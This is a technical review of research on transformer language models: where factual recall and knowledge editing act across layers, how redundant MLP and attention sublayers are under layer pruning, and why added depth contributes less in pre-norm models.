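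The results don't divide consistently by family, either. GPT-2 Large shows a significant early attention effect that GPT-2 Small and Medium lack. In Llama-3.2-3B, the damage came from knocking out early attention, while in Llama-3.1-8B it came from knocking out early MLP layers. The DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. Some of these differences may be noise, because 100 prompts is a small sample for comparing models.

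### Peak layers within each family

The same study measured how concentrated the effects are, using the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2L \sum_i e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the normalised effect at layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 if every layer has the same effect and close to 1 if a single layer has the whole effect. Attention effects were highly concentrated in the Qwen models and fairly even in most GPT and Llama models. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large were exceptions, so concentration doesn't rise or fall steadily with size within GPT-2.

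The bar charts of these coefficients also label the layer with the strongest effect. The table matches these labels to the bars in the order of the legend and gives relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Peak, residual stream | Peak, MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 1 (0.09) | 5 (0.45) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 9 (0.39) | 5 (0.22) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 6 (0.17) |
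| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13 (0.28) | 15 (0.32) |
| GPT-J | 28 | 8 (0.30) | 4 (0.15) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 5 (0.33) | 3 (0.20) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 (0.22) | 3 (0.11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 3 (0.10) | 2 (0.06) |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 | 4 (0.17) | 3 (0.13) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 4 (0.15) | 4 (0.15) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 9 (0.26) | 6 (0.17) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 7 (0.26) | 4 (0.15) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 10 (0.21) | 5 (0.11) |

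For GPT-2 XL, both peaks are two layers below those that Meng and colleagues report, which is reasonable agreement. None of the 13 models has a peak in its upper half.

Outside GPT-2 XL, every peak in the MLP column is between layers 2 and 6, whether the model has 12 layers or 48. This could mean that the layer number stays the same as models grow, or it could be largely a product of the method. The study builds on the code of Meng and colleagues and doesn't give the window width it used. If it kept their ten-layer window, the bias towards layer 4 described earlier could produce much of this pattern.

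The residual stream column avoids this problem because restoring the stream changes only one vector. Its peak layers have a rank correlation of 0.69 with the number of layers, but only 0.19 with the number of parameters. These 13 models aren't independent samples, but the contrast suggests that the peak layer is more closely related to depth than to total size.

Differences between families are also smaller when the models compared have the same depth. GPT-J and Qwen-2.5-7B have 28 layers each and similar parameter counts. Their stream peaks are at layers 8 and 7, and their MLP peaks are both at layer 4. GPT-2 Large and Qwen-2.5-3B have 36 layers each. Their stream peaks are at layers 10 and 9, and their MLP peaks are both at layer 6. The peaks don't match in the 24-layer models, and the MLP peaks don't match in the 48-layer models (layer 15 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in Qwen-2.5-14B). Family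 seems to matter more for whether attention or the MLP dominates than for the layer at which recall peaks.

The relative depth of the stream peak changes with size differently in each family. In Llama it falls from 0.33 to 0.10 as size increases, and in Qwen it moves up and down. In GPT-2 it jumps between Small and Medium, then declines. The two 28-layer Qwen models peak three layers apart in the stream but at the same layer for MLP outputs. The three-layer gap may be an effect of width, but it could also be sampling noise.

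### BERT-type models and BLOOM

*Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* offers older evidence about architecture. The paper trained models to judge whether a claim is true, then reversed the verdict on about 1,200 claims by changing four layers at a time. It used MEND, in which an additional network computes the weight change. The scores are the share of edits that carried over to a paraphrase, averaged over all pairs of six languages.

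| Edited layers | Multilingual BERT, 12 layers (%) | BLOOM-560M, 24 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| Middle four | 77.9 | 70.0 |
| Last four | 78.7 | 59.2 |
| Four at mixed depths | 69.3 | 60.7 |

The researchers infer that models like BERT store facts in their last layers and BLOOM in its middle ones. But BLOOM also has twice as many layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of architecture. The averages also combine how well an edit works with how well it transfers between languages. When edits are made and tested in English, the same layers still score highest. BERT's last layers score 99.7 percent against 96.6 for its middle ones, and BLOOM's middle layers score 93.0 against 85.8 for its last.

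Training also changed which layers were best to edit within a single architecture. After the researchers fine-tuned BLOOM on the English version of the task, Hindi edits worked better in the middle layers (74.1 percent) than in the first layers (65.8). After fine-tuning on Hindi, they worked better in the first layers (92.4 percent) than in the middle ones (85.6). The researchers interpreted this as knowledge shifting to the first layers. Whether or not they are right, the reversal shows that architecture alone doesn't determine the best layers to edit.

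### What probes find in Llama models of different sizes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal vectors. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) probed Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for knowledge supplied in the prompt, rather than facts stored in the model. For each of 50 facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. They then trained the probe to classify which kind of passage was in the prompt, using the model's vectors at the question's last token.

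The two smaller models reached high scores in earlier layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score rose slowly and fell again in the last few layers. Ju and colleagues suggest that this model has enough layers to finish the processing before the last ones.

In another test, the passages gave one of four random passwords, which the models can't have learned in training. A perfect probe would recover 2 bits of information. In the 80-layer 70B model, the actual probe recovered almost nothing before layer 25, 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54 and 0.95 bits in layers 75 to 79. A single irrelevant passage cut the figure for layers 35 to 39 from 1.08 bits to about zero.

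The curves show that the depth at which an answer becomes readable at the last token can change with model size and with the surrounding text, even though no weights store these passwords. A study that reads the last token and finds facts "later" in a larger model may be measuring the same effect rather than where the facts are stored.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, instead studied facts learned in training. They gave Llama models prompts about 50 chemical elements in 11 wordings and trained probes to predict properties such as the atomic number. The probes already did well in the intermediate layers. With the logit lens, the "12" in "The atomic number of Mg is 12" appeared among the top 50 tokens of Llama-3-8B only in much later layers, so the answer was present before it was in the format used for output.

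A probe could also score well by recognising the element, so Lei and Cooper tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. At layer 20 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, they replaced the vector at the word "element" with one they calculated from the other elements and the target's place in the periodic table. With the two best formulas, 70 and 72 percent of the model's answers were within two of the correct atomic number, compared with 10 and 20 percent for shuffled controls. Usable information is therefore present at a relative depth of about 0.25. The intervention stopped working when applied beyond about layer 30.

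Size mattered when the prompt was a question, where the next word is usually something like "The". The element's group in the periodic table became harder to read in the later layers, especially in the smaller models. A comparison based on late layers could therefore make facts look more persistent in a large model simply because it retains more information that it doesn't need to predict the next word.

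### Where newly written facts go

Experiments by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, suggest yet another location. The team added facts to models whose weights had been rounded to 16 levels, keeping each change small enough that the weight still rounded to the same level. To find out where adding facts works best, they trained one part of Qwen3-1.7B at a time on invented facts. Guessing would give 6.5 percent recall.

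| Part trained | Recall (%) | Bits learned per million trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 0 to 8 | 5.8 | 49 |
| MLP layers 9 to 18 | 6.0 | 46 |
| MLP layers 19 to 27 | 13.5 | 113 |
| All MLP layers | 43.7 | 118 |
| All attention sublayers | 25.3 | 117 |

Of the three depth ranges, only the late one gave recall above chance when its MLP layers were trained alone. But training all MLP layers together gave much higher recall than training the late ones alone, and slightly higher recall per trained parameter. Learning the new facts seems to require changes across many layers, which is more consistent with dividing each fact among layers than with duplicating it.

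In a 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, Liu and colleagues allowed every layer to change and measured how much each did. The four quarters of the model, from bottom to top, accounted for 23.5, 24.7, 24.6 and 27.2 percent of the total change. No single layer accounted for more than 1.93 percent, compared with 1.56 percent for an even spread. These percentages measure how far the weights moved, not how much each layer learned. The model also uses a different kind of attention from Qwen3-1.7B, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of size.

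Where the researchers wrote the facts also affected what the model could do with them. When they wrote a set of real facts to the attention sublayers alone, the model reached 79.8 percent recall but answered only 1.4 percent of questions that required combining two facts. Writing to the MLP layers alone gave 90.0 percent recall and 13.2 percent on the two-fact questions.

The late advantage and the even spread are both compatible with the causal traces that place recall in early or middle layers. Liu and colleagues point out that locating an existing fact is a different task from finding the easiest place to write a new one when there is a limit on how far the weights can move. During pretraining, all layers develop together, so later layers can learn to use whatever the early ones supply. In a finished model, a change to an early layer has to pass through many layers that training has already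 fitted to its old output, while a late layer can raise the score of the new answer more directly. A model could therefore recall its original facts at layer 5 and still learn new ones most easily at layer 25.

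## Are MLP layers redundant in larger transformers?

Much of the evidence cited for redundant MLP layers comes from experiments that removed whole layers, including attention. Some models can lose a quarter of their layers, and a few can lose about half, before their scores on multiple-choice tests drop sharply. But removing only MLP layers usually harms models that generate text far more than removing the same number of attention layers. The number of layers that seem dispensable also depends on the test, the model family and how researchers choose which layers to remove.

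### Choosing whole layers to remove

There are about 848 million ways to remove ten layers from a 40-layer model, so researchers need a quick way to rank them. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i^{(l)} \cdot x_i^{(l+1)}}{\|x_i^{(l)}\|\,\|x_i^{(l+1)}\|}\right]$$

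They call this score Block Influence. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream before and after layer $l$, and the average is over token positions and sample texts. If the average cosine is 0.95, the score is 0.05. Men and colleagues calculate the scores on a sample of books and delete the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the model. The table shows how the deletions changed the average benchmark score across 13 benchmarks.

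| Model | Parameters removed (%) | Average before | Average after | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 91.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7 | 62.3 | 54.4 | 87.4 |

These averages combine tasks on which the scores fell by very different amounts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, Llama 2 7B's score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. On XSum, which tests summary writing, it fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The averages also include two benchmarks, CMNLI and WSC, on which the intact Llama 2 models do no better than guessing. Removing layers can hardly lower those scores, so including them inflates the share of the score that the models keep.

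Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, reveals damage that MMLU scores don't reflect. When Men and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score stayed at 43.17, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a run of neighbouring layers instead. To choose a run of $n$ layers, they compare the stream on entry to layer $l$ with the stream $n$ layers later, at the last token $T$ of each text:

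$$d\left(x^{(l)}, x^{(l+n)}\right) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(l)} \cdot x_T^{(l+n)}}{\|x_T^{(l)}\|\,\|x_T^{(l+n)}\|}\right)$$

They find the starting layer $l$ with the smallest distance, delete layers $l$ to $l+n-1$, and connect the layers on either side of the gap. Then they "heal" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text, because the layer after the gap now receives input unlike what it received in training.

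"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tested seven models with 32 to 80 layers. As more layers were removed, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose up to about half of its 80 layers before its accuracy dropped sharply.

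Pruning looked more harmful on other tests. The healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed. Any amount of pruning lowered scores on mathematical word problems and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The removed layers had therefore been contributing something, even where removing them didn't noticeably lower MMLU scores.

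Even if a pruned model performs well after healing (fine-tuning), the removed layers may have been useful, because the remaining layers can learn to compensate for their loss. This matters less for the MMLU results, which healing improved only modestly.

Both studies found that the most dispensable layers were in the middle and later parts of the stack, but that the last layer was important. When Gromov and colleagues skipped the distance calculation and removed layers from the second-to-last downwards, they got nearly the same results after healing.

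Neither set of results shows that the MLP sublayers of the removed layers were redundant on their own. Men and colleagues also pruned Mamba-2.8B, whose layers have no separate MLP sublayer. It kept 90 percent of its average score after losing 25 percent of its layers, although many of its scores were low to begin with. Redundant layers therefore don't seem to be limited to models with MLP sublayers.

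### Deleting or swapping a single layer

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from all four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters). In a second experiment, they swapped neighbouring layers, such as running layer 6 before layer 5. They measured how often the changed model's top-ranked token matched the original model's on a million tokens of varied text.

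The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-choice accuracy without fine-tuning. The middle layers tolerated deletion and swapping well, but either change to the first layer was catastrophic in every model, whatever its size. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts raw token vectors into the form that the rest of the model uses.

Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so a middle layer's output is still of some use when the layer runs one step early or late. Hase and colleagues had noted that arbitrarily rearranging layers badly damages a model, which seemed hard to reconcile with the idea that many layers could hold the same fact. The swap results weaken that objection for neighbouring layers, but not for distant ones.

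Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, had similarly found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

The GPT-2 results cover models with 12 to 48 layers, so very deep models aren't the only ones that tolerate losing one middle layer. But one layer is 8 percent of the layers in GPT-2 Small and 2 percent of those in GPT-2 XL. If deleting one layer harms the larger model less, this may only be because each layer does a smaller share of the computation. A fair comparison between sizes has to remove the same fraction of layers from each model.

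### Removing only the MLP layers

The last layer of Llama 2 7B shows how different the attention and MLP sublayers can be. Men and colleagues removed one or both and measured perplexity on 100 samples from books.

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention sublayer | 7.65 |
| MLP sublayer | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Removing only the MLP sublayer caused 82 percent of the damage that removing the whole layer did, while removing only attention caused about 1 percent. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is part of the mechanism that converts the residual stream into a token. This fits Balogh's conclusion that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small mostly adjusts predictions. But results from a layer so close to the output are weak evidence about the MLP layers below it.

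*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues, 2024) tested more of the model by removing MLP sublayers, attention sublayers or whole layers from Llama 2, starting from the top layer and without fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

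| Model | Removed | Intact | 10% removed | 25% removed | About a third removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Attention | 54.3 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | MLP | 54.3 | 51.0 | 46.6 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Whole layers | 54.3 | 50.8 | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Attention | 58.5 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | MLP | 58.5 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Whole layers | 58.5 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 45.4 |

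Removing the top third of the attention sublayers lowered performance by less than two points in either model. Removing the top third of the MLP sublayers lowered it by more than ten points, which is most of the loss from removing both. (For the 13B model, the MLP loss was 10.3 points. The paper's text gives 13.1, which is the loss from removing whole layers.) By this measure, only the upper attention sublayers are nearly dispensable.

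The results differ across the four benchmarks, however. On HellaSwag, the 13B model's score fell from 82.1 to 56.9 without the top third of its MLP sublayers, but only to 80.1 without the top third of its attention sublayers. On MMLU, removing the attention sublayers had the larger effect, lowering the score from 55.4 to 51.3, compared with 53.4 for the MLP sublayers. The 7B model showed the same reversal. MMLU depends more on factual knowledge than HellaSwag does, so the upper MLP layers may do work that a multiple-choice knowledge test barely requires.

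Tyukin and colleagues repeated the experiment while keeping the last layer. With a third of the MLP sublayers removed, the 13B model's MMLU accuracy fell to 20.4 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They suggest that MLP sublayers work poorly when their input from earlier layers is disturbed. But in their tables for this version, removing MLP sublayers and removing whole layers give identical scores on three of the four benchmarks at every setting. One set of scores was probably copied from the other by mistake, so these results need repeating.

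Part of the contrast between the two sublayers may come from their difference in size. In Mistral 7B, for example, removing 16 MLP sublayers cuts about 2.8 billion parameters, while removing 16 attention sublayers cuts only 0.7 billion.

In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) skipped randomly chosen MLP layers or attention heads in Gemma 2 2B as it processed mathematics problems and code. Skipping a few of either had a negligible effect, but as more were skipped, performance deteriorated faster with missing MLP layers than with missing attention heads. This is weaker evidence than the Llama results, because a single head is only part of an attention sublayer. The rate of deterioration also differed between mathematics and code.

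### Search models can lose more MLP layers than attention sublayers

Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, found the opposite order in models that search for documents. A dense retriever converts each query and each document into one vector, then ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's, rather than predicting the next token.

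Lei and colleagues took their method from *What Matters in Transformers?*, a 2024 study by He and colleagues. The method scores each sublayer by the change in cosine similarity it causes, and ranks MLP and attention sublayers separately. According to Lei and colleagues, the earlier study found that text-generating models can often lose attention sublayers with little harm, but that their MLP layers are critical.

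They applied the method to two 32-layer models. They pruned E5-Mistral, an existing retriever, without retraining it, and they pruned Mistral 7B before training it for retrieval. The scores below measure how well each model ranked the relevant documents, averaged over 13 datasets.

| Removed | E5-Mistral, no retraining | Mistral 7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
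| 8 attention sublayers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 whole layers | 23.8 | 54.5 |
| 16 MLP sublayers | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 whole layers | 12.9 | 52.6 |

Without retraining, the retriever could lose a quarter of its MLP sublayers with little drop in performance, but not half. With training afterwards, removing half lowered its score by less than one point, and removing 24 of the 32 lowered it by about three. Lei and colleagues report the same trends in Llama 3 8B, three sizes of Qwen-2.5 and ModernBERT.

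This isn't good evidence that the removed MLP layers duplicated information in other layers. A retriever can match a question about the Space Needle to the right passage without storing the fact that the tower is in Seattle, because the passage supplies the answer. Search may work without these MLP layers because it doesn't need much of what they store. Attention is still needed to gather the meaning of a whole text into one vector.

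### Does redundancy grow with size?

Removing whole layers usually harms the larger model in a family less. In the ShortGPT experiment, Llama 2 13B kept 91.6 percent of its average score and Llama 2 7B kept 86.3 percent, although the 7B model also lost a slightly larger share of its parameters. The gap was smaller for Baichuan2, where the larger model kept 87.4 percent and the smaller kept 85.1 percent after losing almost equal shares of their parameters. Gromov and colleagues also found pruning safer in the larger and deeper models, such as Llama 2 13B and 70B.

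Tyukin and colleagues' results give less support to this pattern. Removing about the top third of the layers lowered the average score of both sizes of Llama 2 by 22 percent. Keeping the last layer and removing the layers below it instead lowered the 13B model's score by 35 percent and the 7B model's by 24 percent, though these figures come from the version whose tables probably contain a copying error.

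Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. They connected a speech encoder to six language models and removed layers using the angular distance method. To repair each model, they fine-tuned the MLP of the layer just after the gap, along with the small network that connects the speech encoder to the language model. They then found the largest share of layers each model could lose without its speech transcription errors rising by more than 25 percent. The last column is calculated from this share and the number of layers.

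| Model | Layers | Removable share (%) | Removable layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 39.3 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 43.8 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 25.0 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 30.6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28.6 | 8 |

In the Llama models, the share of MLP layers that can be removed rises with model size. In the Qwen models, it is highest at the middle size, which has the most layers. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models both have 28 layers, and only one more MLP layer can be removed from the larger model. Within this family, depth therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters. But Llama-3.2-3B also has 28 layers, and 11 of its MLP layers can be removed, so depth doesn't explain the difference between families.

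The larger models also had wider regions in which the stream changed little from layer to layer, which Moumen and colleagues take as a sign of more excess capacity. Their maps of these regions were almost the same for speech and text, so the pattern appears to come from the original language model rather than the speech training.

These results show how much of a model is unnecessary for one task, transcription. Before pruning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama made slightly more errors than the 1-billion-parameter version on the clearest recordings (2.65 versus 2.61 percent). If transcription hardly benefits from the larger model, it is unsurprising that removing many of that model's layers doesn't make transcription much worse.

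There is much less evidence about MLP layers alone than about whole layers. In Tyukin and colleagues' experiment, removing the top third of the MLP sublayers lowered the average score of Llama 2 7B by 20 percent and that of Llama 2 13B by 18 percent. Removing a quarter lowered the scores by 14 and 12 percent. The larger model lost slightly less, but this compares only two sizes, and both models lost too much for the removed MLP layers to count as dispensable. The claim that larger transformers have more redundant layers is therefore fairly well supported for whole layers but weakly supported for MLP layers.

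### The result depends on the text and the task

In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) checked whether redundancy is a fixed property of a model, in which case different tests should find the same dispensable layers. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They chose the layers either to keep perplexity on web text as low as possible or to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions.

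Choosing layers for perplexity mostly removed a continuous run in the middle and later parts of the model, while choosing them for commonsense removed layers scattered across the stack. With the simplest search method, removing seven layers chosen for perplexity raised Llama 3.1's average perplexity from 10.3 to 21.0, and removing seven chosen for commonsense raised it to 166. The same procedure raised Qwen3's average perplexity from 15.6 to 25.4 when layers were chosen for perplexity and to 7,165 when they were chosen for commonsense.

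Kim and colleagues compared seven ways of searching for the best set of layers. For perplexity, the search method made much less difference than the text and the objective. They conclude that redundancy depends on the text and objective as well as the model.

Moumen and colleagues found that the layers they selected using speech recognition also worked for speech translation. This seems to be the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found, but Moumen and colleagues measured angular distance in both cases and changed only the input, while Kim and colleagues changed both the text and the objective. The two results are compatible if the objective matters more than the text, but neither study tested the two effects separately.

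### Families and measures

Redundancy between layers also depends on the model family. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine similarity between the streams entering every pair of layers. The average was 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.52 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.53 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B. (These figures are converted from their score, the negative base-2 logarithm of the average.) Similarity was concentrated among nearby layers in the first three models but extended across much of the stack in the Qwen models.

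They used this pattern to remove layers spread throughout each Qwen model instead of one continuous run. After losing 9 of 36 layers, Qwen3-8B had an average perplexity of 152, compared with 1,055 when they chose the layers by Block Influence. Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 37 after losing 11 of 40 layers. This agrees with the evidence that larger models tolerate more removal, but 37 is still about three times the intact model's perplexity of 12.

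Yun and colleagues caution that two layers can receive similar streams without performing the same computation. A small change in the stream's direction can also have a large effect on the model's answer. As an invented example, suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.995, so the Block Influence score is only 0.005. If the added vector points towards the output direction for "Seattle", it might still determine the answer.

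Cosine similarity also ignores changes in the stream's length. A layer that doubled the stream's length without changing its direction would score zero, even though every later addition would then count for half as much relative to the total. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that this helps explain why pruning by cosine similarity is unreliable. As ShortGPT's method removed layers, Llama 2 7B's performance declined fairly steadily, while Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed abruptly after losing a certain number. The early results on Llama 2 therefore can't be assumed to apply to newer models, even those like Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to Llama 2 7B and also has 32 layers.

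When Chen, Zhang and colleagues added a measure of how far each layer moves the residual stream, Llama 2 7B kept 91.4 percent of its average score after losing a quarter of its layers, compared with 88.5 percent under ShortGPT. The speech experiments give another reason not to rely on similarity alone, because fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B for speech made its layers more similar by angular distance but reduced the share that could be removed from 28.6 to 17.9 percent.

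Two of the 2026 studies show how much the measure used to choose layers matters. In both, the intact Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity between 8 and 9 on web text. When Yun and colleagues removed seven layers chosen by Block Influence, perplexity rose to 69.6. When Kim and colleagues removed seven layers chosen by their effect on perplexity, it rose to 16.7. With nine layers removed, it was above 2,000 in the first experiment and 22.7 in the second. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from removing the wrong layers, but even the better choice roughly doubled perplexity after seven removals.

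## Why would added layers do less?

Larger models can often do without a greater share of their layers, but the added layers still seem to help. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 openly available base models and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after accounting for width. Each added layer seems to help less than the earlier ones did, and there are three possible explanations for this.

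| Account | What an added layer does | What should happen in deeper models |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Adds an output of ordinary size to a residual stream that has grown | Late layers change the stream's direction less |
| Stretching | Takes over part of a computation that a shallower model does in fewer layers | Each computation stays at the same relative depth |
| Averaging | Adds another noisy estimate of the same change | Doubling the depth halves one part of the loss |

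### The residual stream outgrows the layers

In most current language models, each sublayer normalises its input but adds its output to the stream without normalising the sum. This design is called pre-norm, and the earlier equations for GPT-2 follow it. BERT is post-norm, meaning it normalises the stream after every addition.

Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. (Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly at right angles.) By Pythagoras, the stream has length $\sqrt{l+1}$ on entry to layer $l$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the same square-root rule for independent layer outputs. The angle by which a layer turns the stream then shrinks with depth:

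| Layer | Length of the stream on entry | Angle by which the layer turns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 45.0° |
| 3 | 2.0 | 26.6° |
| 11 | 3.5 | 16.1° |
| 47 | 6.9 | 8.2° |
| 79 | 8.9 | 6.4° |

To turn the stream by 45 degrees, layer 79 would need an output nearly nine times as long as layer 0's. Training could produce this by enlarging the later layers' weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training uses weight decay, which discourages such growth by pulling weights towards zero.

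Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame this growth for the weak effect of late layers. Write $F$ for a sublayer and $\gamma$ for the normalisation of its input. The derivative of the sublayer's result with respect to the stream $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(x + F(\gamma(x))\right) = I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma}\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x}$$

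The last factor shrinks as $x$ gets longer, because adding a fixed amount to a long vector hardly changes its direction. The derivative therefore approaches the identity matrix $I$, which is the derivative of a layer that leaves the stream unchanged. (A derivative close to $I$ doesn't mean that the layer adds nothing. It could add a useful vector that depends only weakly on small changes in the stream.)

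The mathematical argument is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The proof shows only that the variance of the stream grows with depth at a rate somewhere between linear and exponential, while the summary claims exponential growth, which the near-identity result requires. Up to constant factors, the formula in the proof multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, which adds $\sigma$ to it. The standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore rises by about one half per layer, so the variance grows only with the square of the depth.

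The experiments are more convincing. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter Llama models that differed only in normalisation. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first barely lowered accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, removing early layers did little harm, but removing deep ones did more. BERT-Large, which is also post-norm, showed the same pattern. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in the late layers of BERT-base may therefore partly reflect its post-norm design, which complicates the comparison with GPT-2.

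Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, isolated the effect of depth by training pre-norm models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 percent.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
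| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

The paper's text gives the effective shares at 12 and 32 layers as 0.75 and 0.53, which doesn't match these counts. By the counts, adding 20 layers produced only six more effective ones. The other 14 layers of the deepest model may still contribute something a linear function can reproduce. The variance of the stream at the last layer also grew with depth, as the normalisation account predicts.

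### Does limiting the growth help?

Sun and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l+1}$. It lowered perplexity at every size they tested:

| Llama model | Training tokens | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
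| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, scaling lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In the 130-million-parameter model, scaling kept the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. Removing deep layers did more damage when scaling was used, which suggests that the model relied on them more.

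It isn't obvious why scaling should help late layers. In the worked example, if a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, scaling reduces the output of layer 47 from 1 to 0.14 and the length of the stream from 6.9 to 2.3. The layer then turns the stream by only 3.5 degrees instead of 8.2. Any benefit for late layers must therefore come from how the weights develop during training.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested the fix separately in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* and found that it did not improve the use of depth. With scaling, their 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final predictions in earlier layers than the ordinary model did. The loss improved slightly at 360 million parameters, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not at 1.7 billion (1.96 without scaling and 1.97 with it). They trained the larger model on 400 billion tokens, while Sun and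 colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion. The advantage of scaling may therefore fade with longer training, though the two teams' models also differed in other ways.

Kapl and colleagues had more success with models that grew during training. The models started with a few layers, and the researchers repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. So the way a model is trained can change how much it uses its late layers, even with the same pre-norm design.

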